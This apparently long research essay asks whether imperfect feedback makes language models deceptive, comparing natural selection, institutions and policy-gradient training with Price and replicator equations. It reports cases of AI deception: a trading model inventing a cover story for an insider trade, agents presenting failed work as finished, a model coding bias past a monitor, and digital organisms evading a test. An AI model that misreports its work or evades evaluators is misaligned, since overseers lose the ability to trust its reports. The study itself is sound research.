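# Deception under natural selection, institutional incentives and gradient-based training: where the comparison fails

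## The inference from imperfect feedback to deception

Deception is widespread in nature. *Deception* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2017) gives examples from fireflies, crabs, snakes and monkeys, few of which could form a plan to mislead anyone. Institutions also produce deception, as when project teams report that late work is on schedule or students write confident answers to questions they do not understand. More recently, researchers have found similar behaviour in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In each setting, an evaluator scores behaviour and so decides which behaviour continues, and a false impression can sometimes earn a better score. The evaluator may be a predator looking for insects among twigs, a manager reading a report, or a person paid to rate a chatbot's answers.

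Many writers conclude from this likeness that AI models will come to deceive as animals and institutions do. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) starts from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator rather than doing the task. Its stock example is a program that crashed its boat in a loop to collect points instead of racing. On this account, such behaviour turns into planned deception as models grow more capable, and deception "emerges naturally from reward maximization". Part of the support comes from social deduction games, where players win by lying, so that part is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. Whether the conclusion holds also depends on what counts as deception.

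### Functional, strategic and systematic deception

Functional deception is behaviour that produces false beliefs in a receiver (whoever perceives a signal and acts on it) and persists because it does so, whether or not anyone intends it. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Nobody thinks the females have any idea what the males believe. The flash persists because females that gave it ate well and bred.

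That history separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives an alarm call misinforms its group but does not deceive it, since alarm calls exist because they carry true information often enough. Artiga and Paternotte therefore count a trait as deceptive only if it has the function of causing misinformation and does cause it. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. Most biologists add that the deceiver must benefit. Artiga and Paternotte drop that condition, partly because people tell white lies that leave themselves somewhat worse off, though they concede that deceivers usually benefit.

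Students who bluff on exams are an institutional case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that students guess when a right answer earns a mark and a blank earns nothing, and that on written exams they submit plausible answers they have little confidence in. Some do this knowingly and others out of habit, but the marks sustain the practice in both cases.

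*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses an experiment in which one copy of a language model summarised loan applications and a second copy decided on them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model acquired this as a reflex, with no awareness of why, than that it planned it.

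*AI Deception* (2025) and *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also borrow their definitions from research on animals. The latter's stated reason is that researchers have not settled whether it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models.

A false output is not enough for deception, even on this undemanding definition. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit the trade. In a quarter of runs it trades and conceals the trade, but nothing selects the concealment for its effect on anyone's beliefs.

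Strategic deception is deception that the deceiver plans in pursuit of a goal. According to Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, to establish it an observer would have to show that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and picks the misleading output for that reason. When a model plans in this way around its own training or oversight, researchers call this scheming.

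Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, may be an example of deception in animals. He hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and afterwards limped only when the rival was around. A corporate example would be a finance director who hides a loss until bonuses are paid. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts the best-known case from a language model. In an experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio was put under pressure to perform and given an insider tip. When its manager later asked about a trade based on the tip, the model sometimes reasoned in writing that it could not admit to using the tip, and made up a cover story. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the goal, so the experiment does not show that the model developed a deceptive aim of its own.

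Distinguishing a plan from a habit requires experiments that vary what the receiver believes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. For the trading model, Shkolnikov proposes comparing how it treats two falsehoods, denying a trade it made and confessing to one it didn't make. Only the denial protects the gains, so a model that favours both is inaccurate rather than deceptive.

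Deception is systematic when it recurs reliably across many situations, whether or not anyone plans it. The western hog-nosed snake, for example, acts like a venomous species when a predator threatens it and, if that fails, plays dead and gives off a smell of decay. An office also deceives systematically if every department rounds its figures up, whatever the figures measure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found the same pattern in all 11 of the language-model agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) it tested, after experimenters sabotaged their tasks with broken tools, missing files and ambiguous instructions. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or quietly switched to another source, and then reported back with confidence.

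### Three processes that select behaviour

Selection here means any process that makes higher-scoring variants more common, whether or not those variants reproduce. In natural selection, the variants are individuals that differ in heritable traits. A trait that brings more food, more mates or a better chance of escape spreads over generations because its carriers leave more descendants. For a deceptive trait, the evaluator is the receiver, such as a bird that passes over a stick insect. Nobody designed the bird to score insects, and its lineage is also evolving.

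In an institution, the variants are practices, such as ways of writing a report, booking a sale or answering an inspector. Managers, examiners and auditors judge the people who use these practices, usually from documents and figures rather than the work itself. A practice that earns good reviews spreads because the institution promotes the people who follow it and colleagues copy them. People can also see what the institution rewards and deliberately supply it.

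In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human text, and comes to imitate what people write, including their bluffs and excuses. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which it makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and an evaluator scores each one. The evaluator may be a human rater, an automatic test, or a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgements. Policy gradient methods, a common family, make sampled outputs more probable in proportion to how far their score exceeds the average. They do this by gradient-based training, which makes repeated small changes to all of the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction that improves the score. Unlike natural selection, this process does not require models to reproduce or die.

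### The five premises

The inference from imperfect feedback to deception runs as follows.

1. The evaluator sometimes scores a false impression above an honest alternative.
2. Deceptive variants occur.
3. The process amplifies whatever scores higher.
4. Nothing removes the deceptive variants fast enough to stop them from spreading.
5. The behaviour that spreads holds beyond the cases in which the evaluator rewarded it.

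If all five are true of a training process, the resulting model will deceive systematically. If only the last is false, the model will still deceive, but only where deception was rewarded during training.

There is good evidence that evaluators sometimes prefer the false impression. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure. This is an imperfect example of deception, because a grader with an answer key is never fooled by a wrong guess, and guessing raises the score because some guesses are right. Raters without a key provide a clearer example. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and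 the reward model learns this preference. Shi and colleagues similarly attribute sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user whatever the merits, to training that rewarded agreement.

Pretraining supplies at least the raw material for variants. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to text will normally produce some false statements even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. An invented birthday is an error and not yet deception, but an evaluator who mistakes it for knowledge can reinforce the model's tendency to invent answers.

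Amplification is true almost by definition, since a process that did not favour higher scores would not be selection. It happens quite differently in a population of insects than in a single set of parameters.

The inference assumes that nothing removes deceivers, and this is the premise that the animal evidence supports least. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, write that biologists expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to be reliable on average, meaning reliable enough that receivers do better by responding to them than by ignoring them. Among animals, receivers make mistakes, some signallers cheat and selection amplifies what succeeds, yet most signalling does not become deceptive. Something limits deception in animals, and the inference holds only if that limit is weak or absent in training.

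Inferring that a model will also deceive where training did not reward deception is uncertain for a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* documentation includes using a calculator tool to avoid citations in its list of deceptive behaviours to test for. An earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, had shown this behaviour. Behaviour this specific could reflect a broad disposition to deceive, or it could appear nowhere else.

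Animals, institutions and models differ in many ways, but a difference matters to the inference only if it changes one of the five premises. Whether the deceiver eats its victim, as the firefly does, changes none of them. A difference in how long a deceiver can go undetected might change the fourth.

None of the premises involves a plan, so showing that a model cannot plan to deceive does not rule out deception that feedback has selected.

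### A worked example

Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts, and the evaluator approves solved tasks 90% of the time. On the remaining 40% the model can admit failure, which the evaluator approves 10% of the time, or bluff by presenting the failed work as finished, which it approves 30% of the time. Each approval scores 1 and each rejection 0. Over 100 tasks the two policies fare like this:

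| | Admits failure | Bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and approved | 54 | 54 |
| Unsolved and approved | 4 | 12 |
| All approvals | 58 | 66 |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The evaluator in this example rejects 70% of bluffs, but bluffing still earns more approval than honesty because the evaluator rejects 90% of admissions. If *s* is the share of tasks solved, *b* the approval rate of bluffs and *h* the approval rate of honest admissions, the advantage of bluffing is (1 − *s*)(*b* − *h*), here 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The approval rate for solved tasks does not affect this advantage. A more capable model gains less from bluffing, only 0.02 if it solves 90% of tasks, but the advantage stays positive as long as *b* is larger than *h*.

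The model solves as many tasks as before, but its approval rate has risen from 58% to 66%, so someone who watched only that rate might well conclude that the model had improved. Twelve of its 66 approvals, nearly one in five, now go to failures that it has passed off as successes.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the evaluator penalises a bluff it catches no more than an admission it rejects, that both policies are equally good at the tasks, and that the approval rates stay fixed. A designer could change those rates by repairing the evaluator. The two averages also do not determine how fast bluffing would spread. The agents in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* faced the same choice between admitting and bluffing, and often bluffed, but we cannot tell from their behaviour alone whether feedback had taught them to.

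### When an analogy is evidence

Even someone who accepts every example of animal deception may doubt that it bears on AI. Quintin Pope gives a strict rule for judging this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was asking whether AI capabilities would leap suddenly, as human capabilities did once culture let people accumulate knowledge, and only his method applies to deception. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism that produced an outcome in evolution, and AI development lacks that mechanism, the outcome gives us no reason to expect anything similar from AI. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that the company fits armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers don't do this, so they can learn practically nothing about their own cars from EVO-Inc.'s record.

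Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes commentary on AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would make us throw out most arguments from comparable cases, because the known mechanism nearly always fails to apply directly. He prefers to ask what we would have thought had history gone the other way. If the opposite outcome would have changed our expectations about AI, then the actual outcome is evidence. He finds even the landmines informative, because if a company built such cars and still came to dominate the market, we would learn something about how far to trust companies to notice obvious dangers.

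Mowshowitz and Pope are each right about part of this. A fact supports a hypothesis to the extent that the fact is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If biologists had examined thousands of species and found no mimics and no false alarms, that would have counted against the hypothesis that selection by an evaluator with blind spots tends to produce deception. The mimics and false alarms they did find therefore lend it some support, so animal deception passes Mowshowitz's test. But Pope's demand for a shared cause seems correct when we ask how much of that support applies to AI. If deception in animals depended on, say, rival lineages competing over many generations, we could learn about as much about chatbots from the firefly as we can about other cars from EVO-Inc.

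Whether the comparison holds then depends largely on how specifically one describes the cause. "Genes spreading through a population" has no counterpart in the training of a single model, while "a judge with blind spots decides what continues" describes both cases equally well, so anyone can win the argument by choosing the description that suits them. The five premises are general enough that a firefly, a sales department and a language model could each satisfy all of them, but specific enough that each could fail one. Under these premises, anyone who cites the firefly must also account for the other evidence on animals, including the finding that most signals are reliable.

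## How selection works on a population and on a single model

The third premise of the inference is that the process amplifies whatever scores higher. Natural selection does this in a population, but training alters a single model. Whether training amplifies behaviour in the same way is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematics also shows how fast a rewarded behaviour spreads.

### The Price equation

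Around 1970 the population geneticist George Price worked out how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives his equation for separate generations. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*/*W*, *z*) + E[*z*′ − *z*]

Here *z* is the value of the trait in one individual and *Z* is its average over the population. An individual's fitness *w* is its expected number of offspring, and *W* is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov, which biologists call the selection term, is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The rest is the transmission term, in which *z*′ is the average trait value among an individual's offspring and E is an average over parents, weighting each by its number of offspring.

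To apply this to deception, let *z* be 1 for an individual that bluffs and 0 for an honest one, so that *Z* is the share of bluffers. Suppose the scores in the earlier worked example, 0.66 for bluffing and 0.58 for honesty, are relative numbers of offspring. If half the population bluffs, average fitness is 0.62 and the selection term is 0.25 × 0.08 / 0.62, or about 0.032, so the share of bluffers rises from 50% to 53.2% in one generation. If only 1% bluff, the share rises to 1.14% in one generation.

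That assumes bluffers have bluffing offspring. If 5% of their young are honest, the transmission term cancels most of the gain in the half-and-half population. If more than about 12% are honest, bluffing cannot spread when it starts out rare, despite its higher score. So a deceptive trait spreads when it covaries positively with score and its carriers pass it on reliably enough to preserve the gain.

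Harris uses the same equation to show that selection need not maximise fitness. Without mutation, average fitness never falls, a result known as Fisher's fundamental theorem, but with appreciable mutation it can. A type with very high fitness can lose to a mediocre one if nearly every small change ruins it, because its descendants keep losing that fitness. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. An elaborate deception that fails whenever one detail is wrong might lose to a cruder one for the same reason.

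The Price equation cannot show that deception will spread in any particular case. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it tautological because it only divides a change that has already happened into two parts, selection and transmission. This division still helps us compare the three processes, since transmission differs between them. Training carries a model's parameters over intact from one step to the next, so transmission is close to perfect, apart from changes made while the model learns other tasks. But in an office, newcomers may copy a practice badly or not at all.

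The equation also defines fitness as actual reproductive success. A rater's score counts as fitness in this sense only to the extent that the training algorithm turns differences in score into differences in growth.

### The replicator equation

If we let time run continuously and assume perfect transmission, we get the standard model of selection in evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation:

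d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *U*)

The share *p*ᵢ of each behaviour grows in proportion to its current size and to the amount by which its payoff *u*ᵢ exceeds the average payoff *U*. With two behaviours, let *p* be the share of bluffing and *D* its payoff advantage over honesty. Bluffing's payoff then exceeds the average by (1 − *p*)*D*, so its share grows at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*D*.

The replicator equation is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about −4.6 when *p* is 1% and zero when *p* is 50%. The log-odds of bluffing grow at the constant rate *D*. With the worked example's advantage of 0.08, bluffing goes from 1% to 50% in 4.6/0.08, or about 57 time units. Rarity hardly affects proportional growth, so a tenfold rise from 0.1% takes about as long as a tenfold rise from 1%.

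### The policy gradient for two behaviours

Now take a single model that bluffs with probability *p*. Language models choose among outputs by a softmax, which gives each option a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. If bluffing has logit *x* and honesty has logit *y*, then

*p* = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

and the log-odds of bluffing are just *x* − *y*. The model's average score is the honest score plus *pD*. A plain policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on that average.

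A small increase in *x* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase, and the same increase in *y* lowers *p* by the same amount. The gradient therefore pushes *x* up and *y* down, each at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*D*, so the log-odds of bluffing grow at the rate 2*p*(1 − *p*)*D*. This is half the replicator rate when *p* is 50% and about a fiftieth of it when *p* is 1%.

To find how long a given rise takes, define F(*p*) = 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*). The time needed is the change in F divided by 2*D*. F is zero at 50% and about −108.2 at 1%, so going from 1% to 50% takes 108.2/0.16, or about 676 time units, against 57 under the replicator equation. Nearly all of the difference arises while bluffing is rare:

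| Rise in the share of bluffing | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 29 | 5,654 |
| 1% to 10% | 30 | 593 |
| 10% to 50% | 27 | 83 |

Raising the learning rate shortens every time in the right-hand column by the same factor, and the time units are not training steps, so 676 against 57 does not mean that evolution is twelve times faster than training. Comparisons within each column hold for any choice of units. Under the policy gradient, each tenfold drop in the starting share multiplies the time needed by roughly ten.

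When bluffers are rare in a population, their share grows by nearly the same percentage each generation, however few there are, because every bluffer reproduces. A model's tendency to bluff strengthens only when a bluff appears among its rollouts, and a model with a 1% probability of bluffing does so in about one rollout in a hundred. Even then, the update adds to the log-odds of bluffing, so its effect depends on the current probability. An addition of 0.1 would raise a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but it raises a probability of 1% only to 1.1%.

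*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) traces the slowness to this extra factor of probability and proposes an algorithm that removes it. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the learner has to work from samples, the algorithm must weight each sampled action in inverse proportion to its probability, which makes the updates noisier. A bluff that appears once in a hundred attempts would count a hundred times over, even when it succeeded by luck.

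The slowness also makes deception persist once it is common. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By that point, a learner using the plain policy gradient has made tails rare, so it switches slowly. When Hennes and colleagues added a third option that always loses, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a replicator-type algorithm stayed constant. Similarly, if a developer repairs an evaluator after bluffing has reached 99%, so that honesty now has the advantage of 0.08, honesty needs the same 676 units to get back to 50%.

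Developers seldom use the plain version. One popular variant is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts a task several times and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified form that also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. In the worked example, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the division roughly doubles the speed and 676 becomes about 330. The division has a larger effect when few attempts are approved. If the model never solves a task and the evaluator approves every bluff but no admission, a bluffing rate of 1% gives a standard deviation of about 0.1, and bluffing initially grows ten times as fast as it would without the division.

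GRPO keeps the penalty on rarity. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies GRPO with unreliable rewards, sorts answers into good and bad and finds that the share *p* of bad ones changes at a rate proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]² times the gap between the normalised scores of good and bad answers. The plain policy gradient has the same squared factor. Reward errors that only narrow the gap slow the decline of bad answers, while errors that reverse it make bad answers spread.

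*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) acknowledges that the replicator equation is an idealisation of ordinary training. The equation is exact only if the size of a training step is measured in terms of the output probabilities, and standard methods measure it in terms of the parameters. Both kinds of step still end up concentrating probability on the highest-scoring outputs. The third premise therefore holds for the direction in which probabilities change, but it needs a large qualification for the speed, because a bluff that is rare enough may gain almost no probability before training stops.

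### The population inside a single model

The two-behaviour calculation treats *p* as a share of the model's attempts. In this sense a single model contains a population of rollouts, and the higher-scoring kinds become more common from one batch to the next. But the rollouts do not reproduce. The trainer uses them to update the model's parameters and then discards them, and the updated parameters produce the next batch.

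Because all rollouts come from the same parameters, they affect one another in a way that separate animals do not. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for this effect. The probability of a rollout changes in proportion to its current value, as in the replicator equation. But its growth rate depends on a weighted sum of the scores of other rollouts, including attempts at other tasks, and the weights reflect how strongly an update for one rollout affects the other. The equation also has a noise term for the randomness of each batch.

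Because of this coupling, the local advantage *D* may not determine whether bluffing becomes more common. If a model sometimes doubts correct answers, training will reward it for presenting them confidently, and through the shared parameters it may also become more confident about wrong answers. Bluffing would then increase faster than its own score advantage implies, or even without any advantage. The reverse can happen if the model is reliably rewarded for admitting failure in other situations. Similarly, a trait can spread among animals because it accompanies a useful one, and the covariance in the Price equation includes such cases. In a model, though, the coupling runs between situations as well as between traits, so predicting what training will amplify on one task requires considering other tasks too.

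A population of rollouts can also lose its variety. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) compares two methods for training a model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The first rewards the answer that most of the model's own attempts agree on, and the attempts become more alike and mostly stay so. The second also rewards novelty, and its attempts narrow at first but then regain their variety, while scores on a separate mathematics competition also recover. The pattern appeared in models of two sizes and on three sets of training problems. Such narrowing can entrench whatever behavior is common at the time. If bluffing is common, honest attempts may become too rare for later corrective training to reinforce.

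Developers add another round of selection. They save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often train several versions with different settings, then keep the copy that does best on some test. In the worked example, one version always bluffs on failed tasks and another always admits failure. If the developer compares them on 100 tasks each, using the same flawed evaluator, the bluffing version will score higher nearly nine times in ten. With 1,000 tasks each, it will almost always score higher.

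Choosing between whole models in this way is closer to natural selection than a policy gradient is, because distinct variants exist side by side and those not chosen are dropped. Rare behaviour also doesn't have to grow slowly. A version that bluffs constantly can win in a single comparison, even if only one version in twenty does it. But if every version bluffs on 1% of failed tasks, the evaluator can't select for or against bluffing, and the selection term in the Price equation is zero. Harris's model concerns a further step, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide which of these get computing power.

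### Formal bridges between learning and evolution

*Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) connects the replicator equation to a learning rule that Bush and Mosteller proposed in the 1950s. In a simple version of the rule, a player picks an action, receives a payoff, and moves that action's probability toward 1, closing a fraction of the gap proportional to the payoff. A player who bluffs 1% of the time and closes a tenth of the gap after a success jumps to almost 11%. Such jumps are rare, and the far more frequent honest choices each lower the probability a little. The average change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*D*, where *p* is the probability of bluffing and *D* is the average payoff from bluffing minus the average payoff from honesty. This is the replicator equation, and the paper proves that the learning process converges to it as time becomes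 continuous.

One learner can therefore behave like an evolving population although nothing in it reproduces. But this depends on the details of the rule, and in a working paper with the same title, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which it holds. They find that when these conditions fail, another effect appears, which they call probability matching. Psychologists use this term for choosing each option about as often as it succeeds instead of always choosing the best. A learner that did this would keep mixing honesty and bluffing, and the higher-scoring behaviour would not take over completely.

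Imitation also leads to the replicator equation, which extends the comparison to institutions. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares a biological model, a learning algorithm, and a process in which people copy others who do better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. In continuous time, all three reduce to the replicator equation. With steps of finite size, they can behave in drastically different ways, even in games with two players and two options each. Quarterly appraisals and training updates are both steps of finite size, so having the same continuous-time equation does not guarantee that the processes behave similarly in practice.

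A more ambitious line of argument tries to derive gradient-based training from mutation and selection. Picture a parent whose genome is a list of continuous numbers, and an offspring with a tiny random mutation that is equally likely to point in any direction. Whichever of the two scores higher is more likely to become the next parent. Mutations that raise the score survive more often than mutations that lower it, sideways movements cancel out, and so the average step points straight up the slope of the scoring function. A gradient step points the same way. According to Grimmer, Whitelam and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021 for random changes to a neural network's weights. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, obtained another, starting from a model in population genetics. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic form of gradient-based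 training, which estimates the slope from a small sample of data at each step.)

The simple argument relies on several assumptions that are false of real organisms. The scoring function must stay fixed, the genome must have a fixed length and vary continuously, and mutations must be vanishingly small and favour no direction. Each mutation must spread through the whole population or die out before the next arrives, and lineages must not mix genes. The argument still works without these last two assumptions, with many mutations circulating at once, provided that genes eventually mix throughout the population. This condition rules out the formation of separate species.

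Even when the assumptions hold, "equivalence" is too strong a word. In SGD the noise comes from the choice of data, so two parameters that always respond together to the same examples have correlated random movements, whereas mutations that favour no direction produce no such correlation. The length of the average step also depends on how strong selection is, but a developer sets the learning rate separately. The agreement about direction also means less than it seems to. If every mutation is tiny and all directions are equally likely, only the local slope could single out a direction, so almost any process of trial and error would show the same agreement.

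I think these objections refute the claim that evolution and training are the same process, but they only slightly weaken the third premise, which requires only that higher-scoring behaviour become more common. They would matter a great deal for predicting which of two equally well-scoring behaviours a model will end up with.

Grimmer's paper goes furthest in answering them. It begins with an asexual population whose genomes are lists of continuous numbers. The Price equation gives the change in the average genome as the population's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness. Variance therefore acts as a learning rate, and selection cannot move a population that has none. If the population stays tightly clustered, its average follows the gradient of the logarithm of fitness. Mutation keeps spreading the cluster out, so Grimmer follows a random subgroup in each generation. The subgroup's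 chance departures from the average are a form of genetic drift. The mutation rate and the change in variance determine the exact size of this drift.

Adding noise of that size makes stochastic gradient descent and several more elaborate methods faithful simulations of evolution. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) had already fitted natural selection and many learning algorithms into one formula, with terms for the direction of improvement, the scaling of the step, systematic bias and noise. Grimmer objects that the formula classifies algorithms without showing what evolutionary process would produce them.

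Grimmer's derivation assumes that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its rivals' strategies are. It also requires a form of noise that ordinary training lacks unless someone adds it. Adam, one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks, fits the derivation only after a change to its momentum, the part of the algorithm that carries earlier steps forward. The result is good evidence that natural selection can involve gradients, but weaker evidence about any particular chatbot.

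### What remains different

A gradient step changes every parameter at once, each in the direction that improves the score, while a mutation is random. With a billion parameters, a random step typically changes the score by only about one thirty-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of all random steps lower it. This greatly strengthens the third premise where speed is concerned. But training still misses some of what evolution would miss. To a first approximation, each parameter moves in the direction that would help by itself, so a deception whose parts are useless separately gets no more help from the gradient than from selection.

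Natural selection also acts on behaviour indirectly. In animals that learn, genes shape a brain, and the animal then acquires much of its behaviour during its life. Gradient-based training changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. A flaw in the evaluator therefore affects the model's behaviour more directly than a predator's gullibility affects the behaviour of its prey's descendants, which again favours the premise.

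Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in each generation, which can bring together useful mutations from different lineages but can also break up a combination that works only as a whole. Training has no mating, but it can still combine improvements because each update adds up the contributions of all the rollouts in a batch. If a successful bluff requires a model both to invent a result and to leave out the error message, a model that has both habits won't have them separated by recombination. The lack of recombination is therefore no reason to expect less amplification in models, and it may mean slightly more for deceptions with several parts.

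A population can contain both honest and deceptive animals for a long time, sometimes because each type does better when it is rare. A single model has no separate lineages. It may be honest on some tasks and deceptive on others, or mix the two at random, but every update acts on the same parameters. If training makes honesty rare, there is no sheltered group of honest individuals from which it could spread again. Developers can keep an old checkpoint and return to it, which no animal population can do. Without that intervention, the higher-scoring behaviour can displace the other more easily in a single model than in a divided population.

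Chance also works differently in the two cases. A new trait in an animal population may exist in only one individual, and if that individual dies young, even a useful trait is lost. This is one effect of genetic drift. In training, chance decides which behaviours appear in a batch. If a model bluffs on 1% of failed tasks, slightly more than half of batches of 64 failed tasks will contain no bluffs. An update from such a batch contains no direct evidence about bluffing, but the model can still bluff in the next one. Sampling noise therefore tends to delay the reinforcement of a rare deception, whereas drift would often have eliminated it. A tendency to bluff that never appears in the training rollouts can also stay in the model at about its original strength, unless updates for other tasks happen to change it.

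## Where deceptive behaviour starts and how fast it can be learned

The second premise of the inference, that deceptive variants occur, holds for different reasons in animals and in models. A new deception in an animal lineage requires mutations, which are random copying errors in DNA, while a pretrained model has already learned to imitate bluffs and excuses and only has to produce one. How much this speeds up learning depends on how often the behaviour appears at the start of training and how much the model can learn from each judgement.

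### Deception from mutation alone

Deception can arise without any examples to copy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors, withstand harmful mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster, and Ofria tried to keep replication rates from improving during the study. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

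Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating. They looked dead in the test but outbred their ancestors in the main population.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This only partly worked, because organisms began performing the useful tasks at random, some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. He finally stopped the improvement by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

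This is functional deception if a program that records a false measurement counts as a receiver. The organisms had no brains and no concept of an experimenter. The test removed fast mutants that behaved the same way everywhere, so the only fast mutants left were those that behaved differently in the test.

The case shows that mutation can produce such behaviour, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The organisms also presumably already used their inputs to perform tasks, so mutation only had to attach a new response to those inputs.

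Deception usually takes much longer to appear in animals. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an early essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts copying errors in mammals at about one per hundred million DNA letters. In a population of 10,000 animals, each with two copies of its genome, a specific change to a specific letter would then appear about once every 15,000 generations. Many different mutations can often produce a similar trait, which shortens the wait. But a deception that needs two specific changes, each useless without the other, could take far longer to evolve.

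### What pretraining supplies

Human text contains many lies, such as contractors' excuses, fake reviews and politicians' denials. It also contains novels about fraud and much discussion of how liars get caught. A model that predicts such text well must be able to produce the lies and tell which situations call for them. It therefore starts with deceptive behaviours that an animal lineage would have to acquire by mutation. New staff likewise join an institution already knowing how to deceive. A copied lie, like an invented birthday, is not yet functional deception, because pretraining rewards matching the text whether or not the sentence would fool anyone.

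A rough calculation shows how much the starting repertoire matters. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, imagines an evolutionary innovation, such as a new behaviour for evading predators, that takes 40 bits of information to specify. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a random guess would hit the right combination about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, made 5.3 million attempts during that training, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Random guessing would produce a 40-bit behaviour about once in 200,000 such training runs. If pretraining has raised the behaviour's probability to 1% per attempt, it should appear within the first few hundred attempts.

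Natural selection, too, can accumulate the 40 bits gradually if the intermediate steps also help. A model that can already produce the behaviour can skip those steps, so it can learn a deception whose partial versions would have earned no reward.

Developers often add to a model's repertoire of behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes this stage, called mid-training, in which the model imitates examples close to the behaviour the developer wants. Ordinary internet text contains few records of an agent working through a long task, so without mid-training the model might almost never succeed at one. If the added examples include agents that report broken work as finished, mid-training will make bluffing more common in the same situations that reinforcement learning then trains on.

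### Whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes existing behaviour more common. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect the latter. If the pretrained model almost never succeeds at a task, its failed attempts provide almost no information about what success would look like. Reinforcement learning can therefore make progress only where the model already succeeds fairly often.

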